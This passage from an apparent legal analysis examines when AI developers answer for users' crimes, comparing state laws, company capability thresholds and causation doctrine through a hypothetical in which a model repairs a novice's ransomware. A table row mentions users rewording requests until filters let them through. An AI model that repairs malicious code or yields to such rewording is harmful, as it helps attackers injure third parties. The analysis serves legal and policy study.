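New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, came closer than any of these laws to the question of when a developer should answer for a user's crime. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. It then limited this for harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* and Gluck's comparison, such harm did not result from the developer's activities unless:

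- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them; and
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

These conditions summarise much of the common law on superseding causes in one sentence, but the middle one is harder to satisfy than the scope-of-risk rule because many crimes are foreseeable without being probable. Some user of a popular model will almost certainly attempt a serious crime, even though any particular user probably won't. A court could therefore have called the same crime probable or improbable depending on whether it considered all the users or one of them, which is the problem judges had with fertiliser bombs.

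The preventability condition left unclear whether a developer had to be able to prevent the harm before or after releasing the model. Open-weight developers could have argued that the harm wasn't preventable, because they can't stop anyone from using a model after its release. The state could have replied that they could have kept the weights private.

The clause would also have applied to fewer cases than it seems. Apart from weapons, the text the New York Legislature passed covered only conduct in which a model acted with "no meaningful human intervention". If a man used a model to repair his ransomware and then launched it himself, the damage would not have met the definition of critical harm, so a court would never have reached the three conditions. They mattered mainly for someone who built a weapon of mass destruction with a model's help.

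The governor approved the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The amendments removed the old definition of critical harm, along with the clause on intervening people. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

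New York's amended law does not make developers responsible for their users' crimes, because it does not address intervening criminals beyond requiring a material contribution. A developer sued in negligence can still argue superseding cause under the common law. The only argument it has lost is that the legislature endorsed a demanding version of that defence.

### Duties and penalties, not compensation

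These definitions mostly don't help the injured patient in the clinic case to sue, because they determine which precautions a developer must take and when the government can penalise it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as oversight of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can comply fully with such a law in a year when its model helps to injure hundreds of people, and can break it by failing to publish a document, even if nobody is hurt.

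Morrison Foerster reports that New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The money goes to the state. New York's law also expressly denies a private right of action, so an injured person can't sue under the statute itself.

SB 1047 would have gone further by letting California's attorney general seek damages as well as penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for repeat violations. An early version would also have required a new state agency to propose jury instructions for suits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The final text listed evidence a court should consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including whether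 its safety plan was worse than those of comparable companies.

Victims can still sue for negligence and cite a violation of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness, but this might not help the clinic's patient. The law is about incidents with more than 50 casualties, and a judge could reasonably hold that it was not meant to prevent an injury to one patient. The documents it requires companies to publish may be more useful to her than any penalty, because they show what the developer said it would do.

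SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises more can therefore be penalised for more, which gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. However, a framework too vague to follow would be hard to defend to a jury.

### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires extra safeguards. Companies revise these policies often, and in a lawsuit the version in force when the developer released the model will usually matter more than the newest one. Four large developers set quite different thresholds in their 2025 policies.

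Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is someone with a basic relevant technical background. Because the baseline is fixed at a time before ChatGPT existed, a model's help still counts when a competitor's chatbot offers the same help.

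OpenAI's lawyers have used a different comparison in the Tumbler Ridge suits, saying that the shooter moved to another AI model. The two positions are compatible, because the framework is for deciding when to add safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, while a court has to decide what one person would have done. But a developer that disregards rival models when assessing danger can expect a plaintiff's lawyer to ask why it cites them in its defense.

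Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied stronger safeguards to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The threshold did not specify a baseline, but for its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic compared plans people wrote with the model's help to plans people wrote with only the internet. It considered an uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk and an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable. The result was 2.53 times, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, saying it could not rule out that the model needed them.

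That decision shows how a safety threshold differs from legal proof. A company may treat a model as dangerous because it can't show that the model is safe, while a plaintiff has to show that the danger was probably real and led to her injury. A developer's classification of its model is good evidence that it foresaw misuse, but it isn't an admission that the model made a difference to any particular crime.

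Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its threshold by harm across society. Its September 2025 version covered models that give "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift with such weapons to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Under this wording, both the number of attempts and their success rate matter. For cyberattacks, an earlier version required a reduction in overall cost or resources of "an order of magnitude or more". Suppose the whole clinic attack would have cost the man $2,000, including $500 to have someone repair his code. If the model did the repair for $20, it cut the cost of that step by 96 per cent but the overall cost by only 24 per cent, far short of a tenfold reduction. But if he couldn't have found anyone willing to do the repair, a calculation based on cost would miss most of the model's effect.

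Meta's Frontier AI Framework had the most demanding test. Its highest risk level applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, and Meta listed only outcomes that people couldn't bring about with existing tools at the same scale or cost. A lower level covered models that gave significant uplift toward a scenario without fully enabling it. Because the test depends on which tools already exist, one company's release of a dangerous model can keep another company's similar model from meeting the "uniquely enable" standard.

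### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. For both weapons and cyberattacks, the risks it covers include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve.

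The code's definition is broader than the 2023 American order's. It covers skilled criminals as well as non-experts, and it includes models that make an attack more damaging without making it easier. But it has no baseline either, and signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, which they must justify to regulators. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act.

| Text | Whose ability | Compared with | How much |
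|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Anyone's | No access to any covered model | "significantly more difficult" without it |
| SB 1047, as passed | Anyone's | Public information only | "materially enabled" |
| 2023 federal order | Non-experts' | Not stated | "substantially lowering" the barrier |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Anyone's | Public information only | "expert-level"; "materially contribute" |
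| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anyone's | Publicly available help | "materially contribute" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Novices' with some technical background | Tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People's with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated in the threshold | "significantly help" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors' | Not stated | Added harm "at severe scale" |
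| Meta, 2025 | Depends on the scenario | Existing tools | "uniquely enable" |
| EU code, 2025 | Malicious actors' | Not stated | "significantly lowering" barriers |

The table gives each company's threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

### The clinic attack under each wording

One injured patient is too few for any of these laws. To test their wording about help, suppose instead that the man's ransomware spread through a large hospital network and seriously injured 60 patients.

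Under the March version of SB 1047, whether the help counts depends on how hard the repair would have been for him without a powerful model. He couldn't program, so the help probably qualifies, but the cyberattack would also have to cause at least $500 million in damage or comparably severe harm. The final version is easier to satisfy. It covered models "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties, and a corrected program is about as precise as instructions can be. The bill didn't define how many casualties count as "mass".

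By contrast, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't cover the man's attack, even though its 60 injuries exceed their threshold, because ransomware isn't one of the listed weapons and he directed the attack himself. If he had told an AI agent to extort money from hospitals and left it unsupervised, the attack might count, because the agent would have acted without meaningful human oversight. These laws therefore leave out a user who learns from the model and carries out the cyberattack himself. The FRONTIER Act's July text would probably have covered both attacks, provided that ransomware is a cyber weapon, since nobody had published a repair of this man's code.

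The 2023 order would not have helped much, because its wording on barriers applied only to weapons of mass destruction. For hacking, it referred to automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and the model in the clinic case did neither. The EU code's wording on barriers does apply to hacking, but in connection with "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. A model that can repair ransomware for any novice who asks might meet that description, but one repair doesn't show that a model can do that.

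The companies' thresholds are higher still. OpenAI's threshold covered models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind required severe harm, and Meta's list included the automated takeover of a company network protected according to best practice. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. A model could fall below all of these thresholds and still have been the only reason one man's attack worked, so a developer shouldn't be able to answer the patient merely by showing that its model fell below one.

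### Public facts that a model gathers and explains

A model that repeats something anyone could have read in a library seems to add little. SB 53 originally had no exception for public information, but amendments added one for information in substantially the same form as a publicly available source, along with other exemptions (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

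The exception is hard to apply when the facts are public but scattered. Suppose a task requires six facts, each on a different website, and an ordinary person has an 80 per cent chance of finding and understanding each one. Their chance of getting all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A model that collects the facts and explains them in order could raise this to nearly 100 per cent without revealing anything secret.

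Under SB 1047's wording, the developer would argue that an ordinary person could find each of the six facts. The state would argue that "the information" meant the whole explanation, which no ordinary person could find because nobody had published it. Either reading is possible. SB 53 is less favourable to the developer, because six scattered facts are not in a "substantially similar form" to a set of ordered instructions.

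The results reverse if a complete set of instructions is available in a specialist journal that few people know about or understand. SB 53 would probably exempt a model that reproduced them, because they are already public in a similar form. SB 1047 might not, because an ordinary person couldn't reasonably access them. A better exception would combine the two tests and apply only when an ordinary person could find the information already assembled in a form they could use.

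The exception is weak for the clinic developer under any of these wordings. General advice on fixing a common programming error is public, but if the model had given only that, the man would still have had to find the fault in his program. Instead, the model read his code and returned a working version, which no website had. That is closer to doing a job for him than to telling him a fact. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT gave the Florida State gunman public facts would fit such an exception better, although Joshi is suing in negligence, where public availability is evidence about causation and not a complete defence.

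None of these texts specifies when the information must have become public. If a user posts a model's dangerous answer on a forum, the answer is then available from a source that isn't a foundation model. Read literally, the exception would protect a developer whose model later gave the same answer.

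## Proving that a model made a particular crime substantially easier

The clinic's patient could prove that the model made the man's crime substantially easier and still lose her negligence claim. If the model saved him weeks of work on an attack he would have finished anyway, she cannot recover damages unless those extra weeks would have spared her. She needs evidence that he would probably have failed if the developer had used a reasonable filter.

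### How sure each decision-maker has to be

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, quotes the usual civil standard, which is that the jury must believe a claim is "more likely true than not true". Lawyers generally read this as a probability above 50 per cent. The patient first has a burden of production. She must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour, or the judge ends the case. She also has the burden of persuasion, so she loses if the jurors find both sides' accounts equally likely. The developer doesn't have to prove what the man would have done without its model, though it will usually try.

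Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported that the judges at his court who put a percentage on that standard chose figures from 76 to 95. If the charge includes causing a death, prosecutors must prove causation to the same standard. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin with several other drugs, and experts couldn't say whether he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court reversed the dealer's conviction for distributing heroin that caused a death. A 60 per cent chance that a model made the difference could win a civil case but would be far too low for a conviction.

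A regulator can act on much weaker evidence of causation than a court can. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Weinstein's remark that an agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court needs a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would injure 10,000 people. The expected harm is 500 injuries, which is a good reason to require a safeguard before release. But a victim who could show only a 5 per cent chance that the model had enabled the attack on her would lose in court. Companies make the same kind of judgement as regulators. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

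### Getting an expert in front of the jury

Few jurors could look at broken ransomware and tell whether a novice could have repaired it, so both sides will call experts. In federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. Under U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
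- the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
- the expert used reliable methods; and
- the expert applied them reliably to this case.

The modern rule on expert testimony grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended this screening to engineers and other technical experts, so it would cover a ransomware tester.

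*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) reports that many judges had been leaving it to jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The amendment makes clear that the judge must decide this first. But the judge doesn't have to agree with the expert, and two experts who contradict each other can both testify.

An expert in the clinic case could fail this screening in several ways. Judges may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The gap would be very large if an expert relied only on biology trials with students to conclude that this man couldn't have fixed his program. Judges also ask whether the expert considered obvious alternative explanations, such as help from a rival's model. The developer's expert has to meet the same standard, and would need to have tried finding the answer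 on a forum before claiming that anybody could. Judges are warier of research done only for a lawsuit, which could be a problem for both sides because so few researchers have studied novice hackers.

### General and specific causation

In cases about chemicals and medicines, courts ask whether a substance can cause a disease at all (general causation) and whether it caused this person's disease (specific causation). In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Their work helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it couldn't show whether a particular smoker would have got cancer anyway. Green and colleagues explain that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, has no method for answering that question. Courts have adapted its results to individuals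 because they have to decide individual cases.

General causation in the clinic case is whether the developer's model, as it stood that month, could enable someone who can't program to get ransomware working. This should be fairly easy to prove, because the logs show that the model received broken code and returned a repaired version, whereas nobody can watch a chemical start a tumour. Specific causation is much harder to prove, because no log records what the man would have done if the model had refused.

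### From relative risk to probability of causation

Suppose 100 novices try to repair some ransomware without the model and 10 succeed. Another 100 similar novices try with the model, and 25 succeed. If the model never makes anybody worse at the task, then about 10 of those 25 would have succeeded without it, and the other 15 or so needed it to succeed. The chance that a randomly chosen one of the 25 needed the model is therefore about 60 per cent.

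The relative risk here is the ratio of the two success rates, 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5. For every person who would have succeeded anyway, 2.5 people succeed with the model, so 1.5 of every 2.5 successes are due to it. This gives a general formula:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If only 14 people succeed with the model, the relative risk is 1.4 and the probability of causation is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 per cent.

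| Successes per 100 without the model | Successes per 100 with it | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 29% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 67% |

A model that raises the number of successful crimes from 60 to 90 per 100 attempts makes the crime substantially easier. Yet a victim of any of those 90 crimes would probably lose a case against the developer, because two thirds of the criminals would have succeeded without the model. A model that raises the number from one to three does far less damage overall but gives each victim a better case, because two of the three criminals would have failed without it.

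### The doubling rule

The probability of causation passes 50 per cent when the relative risk passes two. Some American courts therefore let a jury decide specific causation if good studies show that exposure more than doubles the risk. Others require doubling. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the families lost partly because their experts couldn't say that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* reports that a federal court in New York took a similar view in 2001, when it excluded an expert's opinion that contradicted the epidemiological studies.

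Other judges are more flexible. In *Magistrini v. One Hour Martinizing Dry Cleaning* (2002), a federal court in New Jersey treated a relative risk of two more as one item for the judge to weigh with the rest than as a "password" to proving causation. In England, the Court of Appeal endorsed a doubling test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, which concerned an office worker at a factory who died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her exposure at work had raised her risk by only 18 per cent. In 2011, the Supreme Court decided that her family could still win because the special *Fairchild* rule for increased risk applied to mesothelioma.

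The formula resolves little when applied to the existing AI trials. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the combined estimate of the ratio was 1.4, which gives a probability of causation of 29 per cent. But their range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62, which gives 62 per cent, so both sides could cite the trial.

Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 can't go into the formula, even though it looks more helpful to a victim. It is a ratio of marks for written plans, and the formula requires counts of people who succeeded. Suppose five people without a model score 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 out of 100, and five people with one score 50, 55, 65, 70 and 75. The averages are 25 and 63, about the same as Anthropic's. If a plan needs 35 marks to work in practice, one person succeeds without the model and all five succeed with it, so the relative risk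 is five and the probability of causation is 80 per cent. If a plan needs 80 marks, nobody succeeds in either group. The ratio of average marks is about 2.5 in both cases.

### What the formula assumes

The formula gives the right answer for an individual only if that person resembles the people in the study. Green and colleagues cite an example in which exposure raises a group's average risk by half. Everyone's risk might rise by half, or a tenth of the group might face five times the risk while the rest are hardly affected. A model might likewise give no help to experienced programmers but a lot to people like the man in the clinic case.

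A plaintiff can sometimes deal with this by ruling out other causes. If genes account for half the cases of a disease and tests show that she doesn't have them, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. Similar reasoning could help the clinic's patient. Suppose 10 in 100 people succeed without the model and 14 succeed with it, and seven of the 10 who succeed anyway already know how to program. This man doesn't, so he isn't one of those seven. If none of the four who succeed only with the model's help can program either, he is one of the seven people left, four of whom needed the model. The probability of causation rises from 29 per cent to 57 per cent.

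The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised the formula because it can miss cases in which exposure brings a disease on sooner. The same problem arises with crimes. If every novice would eventually get the ransomware working, but the model lets them do it a month earlier, the relative risk measured at the end of the year would be one. The formula would then give a probability of causation of zero, even though the model had changed the date of every attack and therefore, in many cases, who was injured.

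The formula is also accurate only if the model never makes a capable person fail. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Suppose a model misleads five of the 10 people who would have succeeded without it, so that they fail, but enables 20 others to succeed. The total number of successes is again 25, but 20 of those people, or 80 per cent, would have failed without the model, whereas the formula gives 60 per cent.

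The patient's biggest difficulty, however, is that her claim is about the filter, while the formula usually compares having a model with not having one. If 25 in 100 people succeed with the developer's poor filter and 16 would succeed with a reasonable one, the relative risk from the carelessness is about 1.6. The probability that the poor filter made the difference is then only 36 per cent, even if the model as a whole more than doubled the success rate.

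### Evidence about one man

A jury should give more weight to good evidence about the man who committed the crime than to a ratio calculated from other people's results. Most of the evidence about him could favour either side.

| Evidence | Helps the patient if | Helps the developer if |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The model found and fixed a fault he couldn't explain | He wrote most of the fix and wanted it checked |
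| Earlier attempts | He had failed for weeks and stopped | He was making progress |
| His skills | He had never programmed | He had written similar programs |
| Web searches | He had looked for the answer and not found it | He had the answer open on his screen |
| Other AI models | He had no other account, or a rival had refused him | A rival had already given him working code |
| Behaviour after a refusal | He gave up when the model refused him before | He reworded requests until they worked |

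Chat logs alone aren't enough to show how much the model helped, because users don't tell a chatbot everything, and a user may claim to be a beginner to get a fuller answer. His computer, forum posts and bank records can confirm or contradict what he wrote. He could also testify, but he might exaggerate the model's role to get a lighter sentence.

Suppose the evidence in the clinic case favors the patient. The man's browser history shows four weeks of searches about the same error, followed by nine days with none. On the tenth day he pasted the code into the model, and within half an hour he had a working version. Two days later he locked the clinic's files. He had no account with any other AI company.

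Her expert then recruits 60 people who can't program and gives each of them the code as it stood before the man opened the model. Half use the developer's model with the filter it had at the time, and half use the same model with a reasonable filter. Both groups can search the web, open new accounts and try any rival model available that month. Eighteen of the 30 people in the first group succeed, compared with six of the 30 in the second. The relative risk is three, so the probability that the man succeeded because of the poor filter is 67 per cent.

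That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 60 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 6.5, and the lower end gives a probability of 28 per cent. Volunteers also have less reason to persist than someone who expects a ransom, though they don't have to worry about arrest. But the man failed for four weeks, which makes him less likely to resemble the six who succeeded despite the better filter. Together, this evidence would make a strong case. It would be much weaker if he had kept searching until the day he opened the model, or if a friend who could program had already offered to help.

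The reconstruction requires the version of the model the man used, along with its filter. Developers often update and withdraw models, so the patient's lawyers should quickly ask the developer to preserve both. They should also ask for records of what other users did after the filter blocked them. If seven in ten of those who asked for help with ransomware never tried again, that is better evidence than a guess about how criminals respond to being blocked.

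### How courts make causation easier to prove

Some plaintiffs could never get evidence this good, and judges have sometimes changed the rules for them. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (Calabresi, 1998), government medical staff had negligently prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of the drug Danocrine. After taking it for a month, she developed a rare and fatal disease of the lung's arteries. So few people had taken such a dose that nobody could calculate a relative risk.

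Her husband relied mainly on two experts. One, a lung specialist, pointed out that her symptoms had begun soon after the overdose, and he had ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease. The appeals court found this enough to show that Danocrine had made her ill. But the government had been careless about the dose, and a normal dose might have had the same effect. This was a problem of breach causation, like the clinic patient's.

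Calabresi solved this problem with the causal-link rule. If conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The careless party must then produce evidence that it didn't. For example, if a vehicle without lights is in a collision at night, its driver might show that the moon was full.

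The clinic's patient could argue that a poor filter is careless because it makes crimes like this one more likely. The developer would then have to produce evidence that a better filter would not have stopped the man, such as proof that he had beaten better ones. However, the rule only helps her link the injury to the filter, and it permits that inference without requiring it. She would still have to prove that the model's help mattered, as the husband had to prove that the drug caused the disease.

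California's supreme court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son had drowned in a motel pool with nobody watching. State law required either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had provided neither. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have witnessed the drownings. A monitoring system is like a lifeguard because it might have stopped the man and would have recorded what he did next.

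The heeding presumption is less useful to the patient. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the user would have followed a proper warning, since nobody can prove how they would have reacted to one they never saw. The presumption is reasonable because most people don't want to get hurt. A man planning extortion wants to cause harm, so a court has less reason to presume that he would have given up if the model had refused to help.

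In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the victims couldn't identify the company that had harmed them. Their mothers had taken DES, a hormone many companies sold to prevent miscarriage, and years later the daughters developed cancer or other abnormalities. California's supreme court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills the victim's mother took.

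Victims of attacks that used an unidentified open-weight model might seek damages from developers according to market share, as *Sindell* allowed against makers of the drug DES. Market share is a weaker guide here because models differ greatly in ability and in how readily they refuse, whereas the DES pills shared a formula. A model with 40 per cent of all users might be used in 5 per cent of ransomware attacks if criminals prefer another. *Sindell* also wouldn't help a victim prove that the attacker needed a model at all.

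Under the doctrine of loss of chance, a plaintiff can recover some damages for losing a chance of 50 per cent or less of avoiding harm. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 per cent to 25 per cent. He would probably have died either way, but Washington's supreme court let the claim go ahead. Courts applying the doctrine usually award a share of the full damages equal to the chance the patient lost. If the clinic's patient had lost a 42 per cent chance of escaping injury and her full damages were $2 million, she would receive $840,000.

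This avoids an odd result of the doubling rule. If an exposure raises the number of victims from 100 to 210, the defendant may have to compensate all 210, although it caused only 110 of the injuries. If the number rises only to 190, the defendant may owe nothing, although it caused 90. Judge Richard Posner has argued for proportional damages for this reason. But American courts mostly confine loss of chance to medical negligence, where the patient had gone to the doctor to protect that chance, and Green and colleagues knew of no court that had awarded proportional damages in a toxic-substance case. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected the loss-of-chance doctrine even for a late cancer diagnosis.

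### Should AI developers face the same rules?

Ramakrishnan thinks American courts can and should ease proof of causation against AI developers. Judges have often relaxed the ordinary rules when those rules would defeat a whole category of people with plausible claims, most importantly in asbestos litigation. According to the third Restatement, many courts are lenient about causation once the defendant's wrong is clear, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. Ramakrishnan applies this to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure where the evidence shows only that the attack might not have succeeded without the model. In that case, strong proof that the developer was careless could persuade a judge to let the jury decide causation.

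One objection is that proving carelessness does not prove causation. A terrible filter makes no difference to a criminal who would have beaten any filter, and a jury that treats carelessness as evidence of causation may punish the company rather than compensate for harm it caused.

However, strong proof of carelessness can also be evidence of causation. The patient's 42 per cent chance assumed that the developer's filter stopped 50 of 100 conversations like the man's, when a reasonable one would have stopped 80. Suppose the developer's filter stopped only 10. Then 90 conversations got through, and a reasonable filter would have stopped 70 of those, or 78 per cent. If, as before, 70 per cent of blocked men would have given up, her chance rises to 54 per cent, which is enough to win without any special rule.

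Shifting the burden to the developer is harder to justify. The developer has the model, the filter and the test results, so a court can fairly ask it to explain what a better filter would have done, but it knows much less about whether the man had friends who could program. A court could therefore divide the burden, requiring the patient to prove what she can learn about the man and placing the burden on the developer for questions about its own system.

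Gabriel Weil would avoid the problem of breach causation with strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to connect her injury to a careless act. She would still have to show that the model contributed to the crime. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges who could no longer openly consider carelessness would either let it influence them anyway or become stricter about causation, though he calls the second possibility speculative.

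### Reasons for a developer not to look

Rules of proof also affect what evidence exists. If the clinic developer tests its filter and finds that it misses ransomware requests, the results can help a victim prove both breach and causation. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. A company that never runs the test avoids creating this evidence. It also loses a good way to show that it took care, but Ramakrishnan fears that companies will often find it cheaper not to test. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test. He thinks the incentive may be stronger for AI developers because no comparable regime forces them to investigate their products.

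Strict liability wouldn't remove this incentive. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still support punitive damages and might lead jurors to award more for pain and suffering. A test showing what a model can do would also help victims prove that the model contributed to their injuries.

Developers can also limit the evidence by deleting conversations quickly. Under federal procedural rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that electronic records were unfavourable to a company if it should have kept them for a lawsuit but destroyed them to keep them from the other side. But the duty to keep records begins only when the company should expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion before then is usually lawful, and protecting users' privacy is a good reason for it.

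Releasing a model's weights goes further, since the developer never receives the conversations. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, the developer risks a jury finding the release itself careless, and that strict liability would remove this counterweight.

A court could follow California's *Haft* decision and make the developer disprove causation if the developer's own choice left the victim without evidence. But an open-weight developer has no logs either, so it might be unable to do so and have to pay for attacks in which nobody used its model. It would be fairer to shift the burden only after the victim had shown, perhaps with files from the attacker's computer, that the attacker used that developer's model.

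## Competing rules for who should pay

A legislature could replace any of the rules that hinder the clinic patient's claim. Some proposed replacements would never require the developer of a general-purpose model to pay for a user's crime, while others would sometimes require it to pay no matter how careful it had been.

### Liability only for applications

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, would regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ramakrishnan cites Ng's view that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs".

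Courts already accept a version of this argument. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's supreme court held that companies that supplied valves and pumps to the navy were not liable for asbestos in parts that others made. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the dangers of every product someone might use with its own. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that if a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, the university should pay for a wrong diagnosis, but the original developer shouldn't unless it had reason to expect the carelessness.

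Ng's rule is harder to apply to the clinic case because the man used the developer's chatbot directly. A chatbot is itself an application, so the rule might not protect a developer that runs one. If the man had instead used a start-up's coding assistant built on the same model, the patient would have to sue the start-up, which could not have trained the model to refuse more firmly and might have no money. Supporters of the rule could reply that start-ups would then choose safer models and demand contracts that protect them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, states that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to their business customers, who have little ability to test the models.

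### Protection for certified developers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies could choose whether to join. If a company joined and met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by users' misuse of its models could not sue it in tort. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

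Ball mainly argues that AI changes too quickly for a single government regulator. Companies update their models almost every week, so the certifiers would examine a company's overall practices, including how it monitors for illicit requests. The certifiers could also try different methods and compete with one another. This system could prevent some injuries, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after somebody is hurt.

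But the clinic's patient would get nothing from a certified developer, even if the developer's carelessness had caused its filter to fail. Companies would also choose their own certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers, but officials may not notice leniency until after a serious crime.

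The lack of compensation is easier to fix. When Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits in 1986, it also created a programme to compensate injured people, funded by a tax on each dose. AI companies could finance a similar fund in exchange for protection. Ball leaves open whether an open-weight developer, which often can't monitor its users, could qualify.

### The Illinois shield

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), required less of developers. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The definition of critical harm was close to the one in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, with the same threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The developer had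 to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but its protection from liability did not depend on following the protocol after release, when a company monitors users.

OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. A better argument for such a shield is that no company can easily insure against a billion-dollar catastrophe. But the shield would protect careless developers only when they did the most damage. A developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could have to pay all of them, while one that injured 100 might owe nothing.

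The clinic's patient could still have sued, because the bill didn't cover an injury to just one person. The bill also left out cyberattacks that a person directs, as SB 53 does, so it wouldn't have covered the man's attack even if 100 patients had been hurt.

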